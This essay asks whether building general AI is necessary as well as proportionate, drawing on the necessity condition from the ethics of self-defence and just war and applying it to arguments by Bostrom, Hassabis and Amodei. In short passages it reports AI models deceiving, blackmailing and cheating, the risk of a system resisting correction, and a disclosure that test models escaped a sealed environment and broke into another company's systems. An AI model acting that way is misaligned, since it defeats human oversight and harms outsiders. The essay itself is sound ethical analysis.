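# Is risky AI necessary? Less dangerous alternatives as a test of whether AI risk is justified

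## What is the argument that AI's risks are justified by the risks it would reduce?

General AI, which the industry usually calls artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled people. Several of the people leading its development think it carries some risk of catastrophe, possibly including human extinction. A common defence of building it anyway is that it might help prevent or contain dangers that humanity faces with or without it, such as nuclear war, engineered pandemics and climate change. That protection might be worth the risk.

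Two conditions from the ethics of war and public health are relevant to that defence. Proportionality requires that the harm prevented be great enough to justify the risk, compared with imposing no risk. Necessity requires that no safer option would do well enough. An act can be proportionate but unnecessary, and most statements of the defence focus on proportionality.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has held a version of this view since before the company had investors. McDowell (2026) records his account of the 2010 pitch, a two-step plan to solve intelligence and then "use it to solve everything else". In an April interview, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AGI and AI in the Military*, Perrigo (2025) asked him to describe the best case. Hassabis turned to climate change and said "I don't think we're going to solve that in any other way" than with more technology, because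 collective action would come too slowly. He added that he would be very worried about society if he did not know that something as transformative as AI was coming, and said, "I think we need the cavalry today." A TIME profile of Hassabis describes a similar hope that free, clean energy would end conflicts over scarce resources.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a more careful version of this argument about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) argues that a superintelligence whose goals matched ours could "help coordinate efforts to avoid war, counter new bioweapons or other emerging dangers". In his view, humanity is choosing between "different risky trajectories", so people who object that no sane society would accept a one-in-ten chance of annihilation are comparing AI with a safe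 world that does not exist. Without superintelligence, humanity still faces some existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects), and Bostrom expects that risk to grow as other powerful technologies arrive. He compares developing superintelligence to having bypass surgery for severe heart disease, which might kill the patient during the operation, while leaving the disease untreated carries a small daily risk that adds up.

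Neither writer quite says that humanity needs general AI to survive. Hassabis's climate remark concerns technology in general, "including AI assisted technologies", and less capable systems might supply some of that technology. Very high AI risk is acceptable in Bostrom's calculations largely because they count the extra centuries that existing people might live if medicine defeated ageing. That benefit is different from preventing wars or pandemics. Readers have to piece together the full argument from what its defenders say and what they leave unsaid.

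### The argument in premises

Some evidence suggests that it is useful to state an argument's premises explicitly. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used a group of language models to extract the reasoning behind 1,943 conclusions that speakers reached in interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. About three quarters of the conclusions rested on at least one premise that the speaker never stated. On existential risk from AI, optimists and pessimists disagreed mainly about forecasts and about cause and effect, and much less about values. Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, both treat human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about how fast AI will advance and whether people could recover from its failures. One podcast's guests are a narrow sample of experts, but if the pattern holds more widely, much of the disagreement is about claims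 that people can examine one at a time.

The defence of general AI then looks like this:

1. The catastrophic risks that humanity faces apart from AI are large.
2. General AI would cut those risks, and by more than the risk it would add.
3. Nothing safer would cut them enough.
4. Waiting to build general AI would lose the benefit, or too much of it.
5. So the benefit justifies running the risk.

The proportionality test applies to premises 1 and 2, which concern the size of the danger and the net effect of general AI on it. The necessity test applies to premises 3 and 4, which rule out other ways of dealing with the same danger. Waiting is a safer course, so premise 3 strictly covers it already, but premise 4 lists it separately because defenders give special reasons against it.

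Premise 2 includes the words "by more than the risk it would add" because general AI could worsen some of the dangers it might reduce. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect AI that can replace human researchers to produce decades of technological progress within years or months. That progress could bring better medicine and better tools for cooperation, but also new bioweapons, drone swarms and weapons that nobody has yet thought of, while governments still make decisions at their usual pace. They reject the common belief that everything depends on giving AI the right goals, so that we lose control of the future if we fail and AI solves our other problems if we succeed. One reason is that some of the new dangers would arrive before a trustworthy superintelligence did.

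### Kinds of AI, and the risk they carry

Narrow AI does one task or works in one field. An example is AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts protein structures, for which Hassabis shared a Nobel Prize in 2024. Autonomous AI pursues goals over many steps with little human direction. Autonomy is separate from generality. For example, a system that only answers questions, but can do so on any subject, is general without being autonomous.

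Some definitions of general AI are more demanding than others. MacAskill and Moorhouse require it to outperform 90% of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic, prefers the term "powerful AI" in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He means a system that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, works on its own for days or weeks, and can run as millions of copies. This definition combines generality, autonomy and superhuman skill, which is reasonable for forecasting what companies will build. A test of necessity works better if it considers these properties separately, because a benefit might depend on one of them while most of the danger comes from another.

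General AI is itself risky because its makers train it instead of writing its behaviour line by line, a process Amodei compares to growing something rather than building it. The result can be misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its makers did not intend, and developers have already seen models deceive, blackmail and cheat. Such faults are a nuisance in a weak system, but a system that is more capable than its overseers and acts for long stretches without them might resist correction, and people could lose control of it permanently. Amodei regards this as a real risk, though he denies that it is inevitable, or even probable from first principles. There has been at least one small-scale warning. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in testing had escaped from a sealed environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, as Fried recounts in *"Welcome to the AGI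 era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Even a perfectly obedient system could still be misused. The skills used to find a cure can also be used to find a toxin, as Hassabis pointed out to Perrigo, and a dictator could use obedient AI to take or keep power.

### A risk can be proportionate and still unnecessary

Suppose an infection kills 100 of every 1,000 people who catch it. A strong drug cuts deaths from the infection to 10, but its side effects kill 20, so 30 patients die instead of 100. Compared with no treatment, the strong drug is clearly proportionate.

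Now suppose a milder drug is also available. With it, 15 patients per 1,000 die from the infection and one dies from side effects, for a total of 16. The milder drug is slightly worse at fighting the infection, but the doctor should still prescribe it. If the doctor chose the strong drug instead, 14 more patients per 1,000 would die, and the 70 lives it saves compared with doing nothing would not excuse that choice.

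The existence of a safer option does not settle the matter, however. If the milder drug left 40 deaths from the infection, its total would be 41, and the strong drug would be necessary after all. What counts is whether the harm that the safer option avoids outweighs the protection that it gives up. (Philosophers of war and self-defence have worked out more exacting versions of this comparison, in which it matters who suffers the harm and how.)

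Bostrom's heart patient analogy shows that declining surgery is not safe, and so that general AI should not be compared with a riskless world. But it gives the patient only three options: surgery now, surgery later or no treatment. A cardiologist would also consider drugs. For the dangers that general AI might reduce, possible alternatives include arms control, defences aimed specifically at pandemics, narrow AI, and a policy of developing protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones. None of these would address every danger, whereas general AI might help with all of them at once, which is a fair point in its favour. General AI should therefore be compared with the best package of safer measures, rather than with each one separately.

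Developers tend to say their standard is proportionality. Hassabis told Perrigo that the benefits of a project have "got to substantially outweigh the risk of harm". He called this a high bar, and it is, but the strong drug might clear it. Amodei applies a necessity test to regulation, saying that rules on AI should "impose the least burden necessary to get the job done". If a rule that burdens companies has to be the mildest one that works, it is natural to ask whether a technology that endangers everyone should have to pass a similar test.

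### What defenders say against the alternatives

Premise 3, that nothing safer would do enough, rests mainly on pessimism about politics. Hassabis's view of climate change is the clearest example. If countries cannot cut emissions together quickly enough, they may do no better at disarmament or pandemic defence, and a technology that needs less agreement between countries starts to seem necessary.

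This reasoning also creates a problem for the defence. In February 2025 Hassabis was just as pessimistic about cooperation on AI itself. He said in Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025) that rules to control AI work only if most nations accept them, and he gave climate as a reason to doubt that they would. Someone who thinks cooperation is hopeless has a reason to discount treaties on weapons, but also a reason to expect developers to build general AI in a careless race, which raises the risk in premise 2. The first effect supports the defence and the second weakens it, and it is not obvious which is stronger. In July 2026 Hassabis offered a partial way out in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, which proposed that the United States set up a body to test the most advanced models without waiting for a global agreement, in the hope that other countries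 would follow.

Defenders of premise 4 give two different reasons against waiting. Bostrom argues that waiting is harmful because about 170,000 people die every day and the background risk of catastrophe continues. Amodei thinks waiting is barely possible. He calls the idea of stopping or substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable" because if one company held back, others would build the same thing almost as fast, and if all the democracies held back, authoritarian states would carry on. He thinks the most that democracies could feasibly do is deny those states advanced chips and use the few years gained to develop AI more carefully.

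Other developers are less sure that a slowdown is impossible. Hassabis's proposed body could coordinate one among the leading companies if the danger were great enough. OpenAI has likewise said that an international organisation should make it possible for the world to slow development when needed. If a slowdown is feasible, premise 4 has to rest on the harm of delay, which depends on how large the other risks are and how quickly extra time would make AI safer. If it is not feasible, that harm hardly matters, though it is unclear how much weight to give this excuse when it comes from the companies that are racing.

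### Where things stand now

Today's strongest models are already general and already act as agents, so general AI is not just a future machine that humanity might still decline to switch on. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, works directly inside other software. According to Fried, its tasks include formatting a legal contract, laying out a circuit board and helping to improve a mathematical result about prime numbers. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, believes the company has reached AGI. In October 2026, Hassabis still put AGI two to three years away, according to the Chinese news outlet 澎湃新闻, in *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). He reserves the term for a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind, so their disagreement is largely about what counts as AGI.

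The open question, then, is whether to build systems that are more capable and more autonomous than existing models. Researchers can already use existing models to help design vaccines or check compliance with a treaty, and they could continue to do so if development stopped. Anyone defending the next generation can therefore count only the protection it would add to what existing models can provide, and has to weigh that against the extra risk.

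## What does the necessity condition require in the ethics of defence and war?

Philosophers have thought hardest about comparing extra protection with extra harm in the case of self-defence. On the usual view, a person may harm someone in self-defence only if four conditions hold. First, the defender must face an unjustified threat. Second, there must be some reason to put the defender's interests ahead of the target's, usually that the target is liable, meaning that they have lost, through their own conduct, the right not to suffer a certain harm. Third, the force must be proportionate to the threat. Fourth, it must be necessary to avert the threat. Seth Lazar (2012), in *Necessity in Self-Defense and War*, complained that philosophers had written much about the first three conditions and neglected the fourth.

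Lazar starts from a simple view of necessity and finds that nearly every part of it needs changing. On this view, force is necessary if the defender could not avert the threat by doing the attacker less harm, so someone who can stop a would-be murderer by breaking her leg must not kill her.

### From least harm to a trade-off

The simple view counts only harm to the attacker, but necessity has to take account of harm to everyone. Suppose a defender can stop an attacker by shooting her in the arm or the leg. Either wound would be equally bad for her, but a shot at the leg might also hit a bystander, so he should aim at the arm. Proportionality alone doesn't explain this. If he is protecting nine other people as well as himself, injuring a bystander to save ten lives may well be proportionate, but it is still wrong if he could save all ten without injuring the bystander.

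It should not count everyone's harm equally, though. Suppose the leg shot would injure the bystander but still do less total harm, because the arm shot would hurt the attacker badly. The defender should still aim at the arm, since the bystander has nothing to do with the attack. Lazar therefore replaces harm with morally weighted harm, which counts more or less depending on who suffers it and how it comes about.

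Suppose a hidden button under the defender's desk would raise an impenetrable barrier, but he has no way of knowing about it and shoots the attacker dead. The killing was unnecessary given all the facts, but necessary given what a reasonable person could have known at the time. Philosophers call these standards fact-relative and evidence-relative, and Lazar uses the second. One of his reasons is that there is almost always some less lethal way to stop an attacker, even if the defender doesn't know it. For example, a bullet in exactly the right place would usually disable her. A fact-relative standard would therefore forbid nearly all lethal defence, which Lazar calls "a very short route to pacifism".

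Steinhoff (2015), in *Self-Defense and the Necessity Condition*, makes the same point with a cowboy who shoots a hired killer creeping up behind him. The killer turns out to have had a rare condition that would have sent him running if anyone had said "Boo". It would be absurd to tell the cowboy that he should have held his fire. (Fact-relative rules are not useless as guides, however. Steinhoff points out elsewhere that recipes and most penal codes take that form.)

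The evidence-relative standard can also be the harsher one. Suppose a defender throws a grenade at an attacker standing next to a bystander, when a single rifle shot would have spared the bystander, and by luck nobody gets hurt. The defender still acted unnecessarily, because the standard judges the risk of harm as it looked beforehand, and he had no good reason to take that risk.

The largest change comes when the options are not equally likely to work. Suppose that shooting the attacker has a 0.9 chance of saving the defender's life, while disarming her would only break her rib but has a 0.5 chance of saving him. If necessity always favoured the mildest option that might work, the defender would have to disarm her even if the chance of success were 0.1, which would give his own life very little weight.

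One possible fix is to let the defender choose whichever proportionate option is most likely to work, and forbid only harm that does nothing to improve his chances. That rule lets him shoot when disarming has a 0.5 chance of success, but it also lets him shoot when disarming has a 0.85 chance, so he could kill the attacker instead of breaking her rib for an extra 0.05. Under this rule, any gain in the chance of success, however small, would also justify shooting when doing so would lead the attacker to use a bystander as a shield. Treating "similar" chances as equal does not help much, because the same problem arises at the edge of whatever counts as similar.

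Lazar concludes that no threshold works and that a defender has to weigh the risk of harm against protection. Under his final definition, a defensive harm is necessary if a reasonable person with the defender's evidence would judge that, for any less harmful option, the reduction in the risk of harm would not outweigh the loss of protection.

A rough calculation shows how much then depends on the moral weighting. If we ignore the broken rib and assume that shooting always kills the attacker, then when disarming her has a 0.5 chance of success, shooting her instead raises the defender's chance of survival by 0.4. Shooting is therefore necessary only if her death counts for less than 0.4 of his. When disarming has a 0.85 chance, her death has to count for less than 0.05 of his. Intuitions seem to shift in the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) suggests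 that killing an attacker seems necessary if it has a 0.9 chance of success and breaking her arm has a 0.1 chance, but perhaps not if breaking her arm has a 0.7 chance.

### Harm inflicted and harm averted

Lazar writes each option as a pair of numbers, the morally weighted harm it inflicts followed by the harm it averts. The first two rows below are his, and the other two are the mild and strong drugs from the earlier medical example, in deaths per 1,000 patients.

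| Milder option | Harsher option | Extra harm inflicted | Extra harm averted | Is the harsher option necessary? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [10, 10] | [11, 10] | 1 | 0 | No |
| [10, 10] | [15, 14] | 5 | 4 | No |
| [1, 85] | [20, 90] | 19 | 5 | No |
| [1, 60] | [20, 90] | 19 | 30 | Yes |

In the first row, the extra unit of harm achieves nothing, so even the simple view would reject the harsher option. In the second row, the harsher option averts four more units of harm but inflicts five more, so one unit serves no purpose. Lazar regards this as the same fault in a less obvious form, so he thinks his definition keeps the ordinary meaning of "unnecessary" even though it covers options that differ in effectiveness.

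On this account, an option that satisfies necessity normally satisfies proportionality too. Necessity requires comparing the option with every alternative, which usually includes doing nothing, whose pair is [0, 0]. That comparison with doing nothing is the proportionality test. An option can still be proportionate without satisfying necessity, like the strong drug in the third row.

There is an exception, which arises only when someone has no proportionate option, not even doing no harm. Suppose an attacker is about to break a man's wrist while he is standing on a pressure pad. If he keeps his foot on the pad, a dart will kill the attacker, and if he lifts it, a different dart will put her in hospital for a year. Lifting his foot satisfies necessity, because it does less harm and protects him just as well. But a year in hospital is out of proportion to a broken wrist. Lazar thinks the man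 should lift his foot as the lesser evil, but cannot call it justified self-defence.

Several options can satisfy the necessity condition at once. Suppose a defender can shoot his attacker, behead her with a samurai sword, disarm her by breaking her arm, or do nothing. Shooting is the most likely to save him, while the sword and disarming give him the same, smaller chance. The sword fails the condition because it kills her and works no better than breaking her arm. Shooting passes if the better chance of survival is worth the greater harm to her, and disarming passes because the chance of saving his life is worth breaking her arm. The defender may choose either, so he may accept more danger to spare his attacker.

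### When less harm is the wrong choice

Jeff McMahan, in *The Limits of Self-Defense*, independently arrived at a similar trade-off. He criticizes the traditional rule that a defender should choose the least harmful of the options most likely to succeed. He begins with a victim who is certain to stop a culpable would-be killer whether she breaks his arm or acts in a way that breaks an innocent bystander's finger. She should break the attacker's arm, even though a broken finger is the smaller injury, because the attacker is liable to be harmed and the bystander is not.

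In his second case, the victim faces two killers. She can kill both, which gives her a 99% chance of survival and leaves her with a minor injury, or she can disable them harmlessly, which makes her completely safe but kills a bystander. The second option is plainly wrong, even though it kills fewer people and gives her a better chance of survival. However, proportionality already explains why, since saving one innocent person does not justify killing another.

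McMahan therefore adds a case in which both options are proportionate. Ten culpable attackers are about to kill 100 innocent people. A third party could kill all ten attackers, with a 99% chance of saving all 100 victims. Or the third party could kill one attacker and, as a side effect, two bystanders, which would certainly save all 100. If all the victims die when the first option fails, that option leads to 11 deaths on average (ten attackers and one victim), and the second leads to three. McMahan thinks the third party should choose the first option. Counting only innocent deaths would fit his verdict, since the first option leads to one on average and the second to two.

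Harm should not always fall on the guilty, however. In another of McMahan's cases, the victim can either kill her attacker or disable him harmlessly in a way that gives a bystander a painful bruise. She should bruise the bystander. McMahan does not think any simple formula explains all of these verdicts, but he suggests working them out by treating the less harmful option as the default and asking what the more harmful one would add. If a victim can disable a murderer but would be bruised in the process, the only benefit that killing him adds is that she avoids the bruise, and nobody may kill for that. If disabling him would leave her with two broken legs, killing him might be a proportionate way to avoid that injury, and would then count as necessary.

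She could still choose to accept the broken legs. McMahan suspects that someone with a duty to defend her could not make that choice for her if both options were equally burdensome for the rescuer. So while a person can choose to run an extra risk to spare others, it is less clear that government officials can accept that risk on behalf of the people they are supposed to protect.

McMahan also raises a problem for any method that compares options two at a time. Option A might be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C, because different considerations can matter in each comparison. Someone who eliminated C in favour of B, and then B in favour of A, might have discarded an option better than A. This is a reason to check the final choice against every eliminated option. It may not be a reason to prefer one method over another, because McMahan thinks other methods may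 face the same difficulty.

### How much extra risk should a defender accept?

Steinhoff thinks all this is too kind to attackers. He favours a rule based on German law, under which a defender has to use the mildest of the means that promise a safe, instant and conclusive defence. If none do, the defender has to use the mildest of the means that promise the best result. He doesn't have to choose a milder option if it is even slightly less effective, though he may.

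To defend this rule, Steinhoff describes a type of attack in which lethal force makes the victim practically certain to survive and a taser gives her a 99% chance. If victims had to use tasers, one innocent person would die in every 100 attacks. He asks why a person who may kill 100 culpable attackers, if that is the only way to save her life, may not kill one to raise her chance of survival from 99% to 100%. He also notes that Lazar calls such a heavy discount on attackers' interests implausible without arguing that it is. Lazar's definition would still permit the discount if a "reasonable" person could accept it.

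That last criticism seems right. Lazar tells us what to compare but not how much weight to give each thing. In the taser case, the lethal policy kills 100 attackers for each victim it saves, so anyone who gives a culpable attacker's life more than a hundredth of the weight of a victim's should prefer the taser. It is hard to see how a definition of necessity could determine how much an attacker's life should weigh.

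In Steinhoff's view, a culpable attacker who suffers unnecessary force has no grounds for complaint. He thinks defenders should still avoid such force because they might have misread the situation. The supposed murderer might, for instance, be hallucinating on a drug that someone else slipped into her drink. A habit of using only necessary force makes defenders less likely to harm innocent people needlessly, so he treats the necessity condition as a precaution against their mistakes.

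His harsh rule does not justify a defender in endangering bystanders, since he thinks that harm to them needs a separate justification. Philosophers call this a lesser-evil justification. It permits harming people who are not liable in order to prevent much greater harm. The standard example is a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the one person still has a right not to be killed. That is why the harm prevented must be substantially greater than the harm done, and many people think that such victims have a claim to compensation.

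Lazar expects that harming people who are not liable to be harmed will fail the necessity test in almost all likely cases, because their interests carry so much extra weight. It can pass if the harm is very slight and averts something very serious. He also thinks a lesser-evil justification probably has to satisfy necessity. So the condition is, if anything, stricter when the people at risk have done nothing wrong, which is true of most people a dangerous technology might kill.

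### War as a last resort

One of the traditional conditions for a just war is that it be a last resort. Thomas Hurka (2008), in *Proportionality and Necessity*, treats this as the necessity condition applied to the decision to go to war. The condition is hard to apply because usually no alternative would achieve everything the war would, and alternatives carry risks of their own. If diplomacy fails to reverse an invasion, for example, the delay may give the aggressor time to arm and make the eventual war bloodier. Hurka therefore subtracts each alternative's relevant harms from its relevant benefits. War is a last resort only if its net effect is better than that of every alternative, and in this sense necessity is a comparative form of proportionality.

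Necessity does not require a government to try every alternative before going to war. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *War* observes that some alternative nearly always has a chance of working. If diplomacy would do less harm but is less likely to succeed, the question is whether the reduction in expected harm is large enough that the government must accept the lower chance. People almost always overestimate what military force will achieve and overlook its unintended effects, and the entry gives this as a reason to keep strict legal limits on preventive war. Hurka's example of a war that failed the necessity condition is the 2003 invasion of Iraq. United Nations inspectors could have dealt with any weapons of mass destruction, so at least for that purpose the war was not a last resort.

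Lazar thinks that if the same standard of necessity applied to soldiers and individual defenders, soldiers would find it much harder to satisfy. Soldiers often cannot tell whether the threat to their country is real and unjustified, or whether the particular people they shoot are liable to be killed, and the death of any one enemy soldier may contribute almost nothing to victory. He concludes that the standard for war has to be more permissive, since otherwise hardly any killing in war would be justifiable. A pacifist could accept the same premises but keep the stricter standard, and conclude that almost all killing in war is unjustifiable.

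#### The baseline

Whether a war does more good than harm depends on what it is compared with. Suppose a war to remove a dictator would kill 10,000 civilians, and he would otherwise kill 100,000. Compared with leaving him in power, the war saves 90,000 lives. Hurka describes two cases in which the obvious baseline, what the country would do if it did not fight, gives the wrong answer.

In the first case, a country is considering an immensely destructive war over something trivial. If it does not fight that war, it will fight an even worse one with no just cause at all. Its readiness to do something worse cannot make the first war proportionate. In the second, two countries are considering identical wars. If they stay at peace, one will spend the money on its poor and the other on tax breaks for the rich. It would be strange if the more generous country's war were harder to justify for that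 reason alone. Hurka therefore proposes comparing a war with the least beneficial alternative that is morally permissible. The baseline then depends partly on a moral judgement, and nobody can justify a harmful act by saying they would otherwise have done something worse.

#### Which benefits count

Hurka also excludes some benefits altogether. An otherwise disproportionate war does not become proportionate because it raises GDP, as the Second World War did when it ended the Depression, or because bored soldiers would enjoy the fighting or the war would inspire great art. The benefits that count are mainly those that are part of the just cause, such as repelling an invasion. Once a war has such a cause, a few other aims can also count, including disarming the aggressor and deterring future aggressors. When Argentina seized the Falkland Islands in 1982, so few people lived there that recovering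 the islands may not have been enough to justify a war. Hurka thinks deterrence may have contributed more than recovering the islands to making Britain's response proportionate.

Even economic benefits may sometimes count in favour of war. If Saddam Hussein had conquered Saudi Arabia as well as Kuwait in 1990 and driven up the price of oil, many people would think that protecting the world economy strengthened the case for fighting him. Hurka tentatively suggests that this benefit would count because it comes from achieving the just cause itself, whereas a boom in arms production would not because it comes only from the means of pursuing that cause.

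The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on war is more doubtful about excluding economic gains in principle, because economic progress saves lives. That seems a fair objection to excluding them entirely, although it does not show that ordinary prosperity could justify much killing. Whether such gains count would matter a lot to an argument like Bostrom's, which relies heavily on longer lives as well as on averting catastrophes.

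Hurka applies hardly any such filter to harms. If a war damages the economy or prevents the creation of great art, those losses count against it in full. He also gives extra weight to harms people actively cause, and still more to harms they intend. Many just war theorists would forbid a government to deliberately kill 10,000 civilians by bombing foreign cities, even if that were the only way to save 100,000 of its own civilians from terrorists.

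#### Which alternatives count

The limits on which benefits count also limit which alternatives count. The United States might well have done more good by spending the cost of the 1991 Gulf War on development aid to Africa. Hurka does not think this made the war unnecessary, because aid would not have achieved any of the war's aims. On his view, a government has to consider only other ways of getting the same benefits.

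Several philosophers now dispute this, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates their point with a case from Helen Frowe. Two runaway trolleys are each about to kill five people, and a bystander has time to divert only one. Diverting the first would kill a workman, while the second could go down an empty track. Diverting the first trolley is the only way to save the five people in its path, but it still seems wrong, because the bystander could save five others without killing anyone. If that is correct, an alternative can count even if it averts a different harm, provided that the good it does is at least as great. The case depends on there being time for only one rescue, so it tells against the Gulf War only if the war really did use up resources that would otherwise have gone to something like aid. (Whether an alternative also counts when it depends on other people's cooperation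 is a separate dispute.)

### One condition or two?

If necessity and proportionality both compare harms with benefits, there may seem little point in separating them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on war suggests that necessity should compare all available options, including doing nothing, which would make proportionality part of necessity. The entry calls this a technical point with little practical effect, but it helps explain why Hurka says that a war can be a last resort and still be disproportionate, while Lazar says that necessity normally guarantees proportionality. Even if a destructive war is the only way to achieve some aim, it fails Lazar's necessity test if doing nothing would be better.

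In 2015 Steinhoff objected that Lazar's account no longer kept the two conditions logically separate, which he considered a defect in a theory of self-defence. For war, however, he favours merging them, and he defends this combination of views in *Reply to Critics* (2023).

Suzanne Uniacke argues against merging necessity and proportionality. In her view, a necessity judgement is mainly a prediction about what will work, and a proportionality judgement is about which of two things matters more. Suppose children are suffering from the heat in a locked car, and the only tools available are someone's valuable antique war club and a screwdriver. Whether the rescuer needs the club depends on how well a screwdriver breaks toughened glass. Whether the children matter more than the club is a separate question, and they clearly do. If there is also a brick that would work just as well, using the club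 is unnecessary even though it would be proportionate. Steinhoff might reply that the club is disproportionate compared with the brick, but Uniacke thinks this tacitly changes the comparison from the children and the club to the club and the brick.

She finds the same distinction in the 1884 English case *Dudley and Stephens*, in which two shipwrecked sailors killed and ate a cabin boy. The jury accepted that the sailors would otherwise have died before rescue came, but the court refused to accept that killing him was the lesser evil.

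Uniacke's distinction is clearest when the alternatives work equally well. It is less clear with the screwdriver, because someone has to decide how much extra danger to the children is worth accepting to save the club. She grants that such judgements involve values, though she thinks they remain mostly predictive. That is plausible when an antique is at risk. But if breaking the window might kill a passer-by, the rescuer could predict the results of each method perfectly and still not know which to use.

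Options like those seem to require a single calculation of the kind Lazar and Hurka describe. Asking the two questions separately is still useful in practice, because a government that has shown that a war would do more good than harm may think its case is complete before it has compared the war with inspections or sanctions.

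## Does a condition on defensive force apply to building a risky technology?

Cases of self-defence usually involve an attacker, and much of the argument about necessity concerns how little the attacker's interests should count. Building general AI involves no attacker, since viruses and ageing kill people without anyone intending it. Somebody would have to start a nuclear war, but a failed AI would kill billions of people who had no part in starting one.

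The necessity condition's comparison between options seems to carry over to AI, since the condition is, if anything, stricter when the people at risk are innocent. But each kind of harm and benefit may need a different weight than it gets in cases of defensive force.

### Harming people who have done nothing wrong

Developers cannot say that the people their systems might kill are liable to be killed, so they seem to need a lesser-evil justification, which is much harder to establish. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person attacked by a gang may kill many of the attackers to save her own life, but killing one innocent person is justified only if it saves considerably more than one life.

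It is unclear how many lives an act must save to justify killing one person as a side effect. Rodin (2011), in *Justifying Harm*, notes that discussions of runaway trolleys usually assume the number is five. He thinks the standard should be especially strict for death, because nobody can compensate the dead. If someone burns a farmer's field to stop a wildfire, the farmer's right survives as a claim to payment. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* points out that people often treat compensation as necessary to justify useful but risky activities. Compensation would be impossible after human extinction, because nobody would be left to pay or receive it.

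Some invented figures show how much the standard matters. Suppose that dangers other than AI pose a 10% existential risk, and that general AI would cut this to 4% but add a 3% risk of its own. If we simply add the risks, general AI lowers the total from 10% to 7%, which is a clear improvement. But it averts six percentage points of risk and adds three, and this two-to-one ratio falls well short of the five-to-one standard. To meet that standard, general AI could add no more than 1.2 points.

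Setting the standard as high as possible just to be careful would be a mistake. Helen Frowe argues in *Lesser-Evil Justifications for Harming* (2018) that people who have a lesser-evil justification for harming some in order to save others are ordinarily required to act on it, since they are in effect rescuers. Not all philosophers agree, but if she is right, a developer with a good enough case would have a duty to build general AI, unless doing so required too great a sacrifice from the developer, and a government that stopped the project would be preventing a rescue.

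Some philosophers, including Jonathan Quong, think that people defending themselves may give their own lives extra weight, and so may sometimes kill an innocent person who threatens them. The usual example is a man whom the wind has blown down a well and who will crush the person at the bottom. A government might try to avoid the lesser-evil standard by similarly claiming that it may put its own citizens first. But such a permission could also seem to justify killing bystanders, so philosophers who accept it add principles to limit it. Foreigners who would die if another country's AI went wrong are much more like bystanders than like the falling man.

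### A risk is not a certain harm

Developers who build general AI may end up killing nobody, which makes their choice unlike firing a gun at someone. The legal scholar Barbara Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, argues that moral principles designed to avoid adding up harms and benefits across people work only in a few odd cases. If we applied them to every ordinary activity that puts others at some risk, they would rule out doing anything. A right not to be killed therefore can't be a right against every small chance of being killed. Quong similarly holds that pedestrians have no right that others refrain from careful driving, because it does so much good overall.

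However, a low probability of harm is not an excuse by itself. Rodin thinks a person may use lethal force to avoid having to play Russian roulette, even if only one chamber in ten is loaded. The careful driver differs from the roulette player partly because driving is a useful practice.

Rodin also asks why a planner may build a road on which some drivers will foreseeably die. The planner does not intend the deaths, but Rodin gives other reasons too. The road is only a remote cause of the deaths, and the drivers choose to use it, benefit from it and, in a democracy, have some say in its design. Of these reasons, the one about benefits applies best to general AI. Building AI might also be only a remote cause of a disaster, for example if a terrorist chose to misuse a model. But nobody can avoid the danger of extinction by choosing not to use AI, and few people have had any say in whether companies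 should build it.

Comparing options deals with accumulating risk better than setting a maximum acceptable risk for each release, because every release then has to bring enough extra protection to justify its own extra risk. In 2023, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson put the highest extinction risk he would accept from continued AI development at 2%, partly because he hoped AI would save humanity from other dangers. Olle Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, warns against applying such a limit separately to each new model. If each release carried an independent 2% risk, humanity would be more likely than not to be extinct after 35 releases.

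### The patient who needs an operation

Bostrom's surgery analogy is the best argument for abandoning the defensive model altogether. A surgeon may operate on someone who has done nothing wrong, and risk killing them, without having to save five other patients to justify it. The operation only has to improve this patient's prospects. If humanity is the patient, reducing total risk from 10% to 7% is enough justification, and the five-to-one standard doesn't apply.

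The analogy also explains why a very large risk might be acceptable, since it makes sense to have a more dangerous operation when the outlook without surgery is worse. Bostrom thinks the outlook for everyone now alive is about as bad as it could be. In reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on superintelligence, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he writes that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", because ageing and disease will kill nearly all of us within decades.

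But the analogy wrongly merges two threats into one illness that is fatal to one patient. Ageing kills every individual but not humanity, because new people are born. A nuclear war or a pandemic might kill humanity, but it is far from certain to happen. The operation would also endanger everyone who might be born later, not only the people who are already dying. Bostrom says openly that he considers only the interests of existing people and leaves future generations for later work. Häggström objects in *Full speed ahead!* that many existing people, himself included, care about those generations.

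A patient also normally consents. Häggström's earlier paper opens with a taxi driver who asks the family in the back for permission to jump a drawbridge as it opens, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing them. Häggström accepts that requiring everyone's consent to general AI would give each person a veto and amount to a ban. He would settle for clear democratic approval, which he later describes as the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent.

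Surgeons operate on unconscious patients when there is no time to wait, on the assumption that they would agree. A defender of the analogy could cite this practice, but humanity, unlike those patients, can be asked. Häggström expects that most people would refuse even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for the chance to live to 1,000. This is a guess, but Bostrom's life-expectancy calculations don't show that it is wrong.

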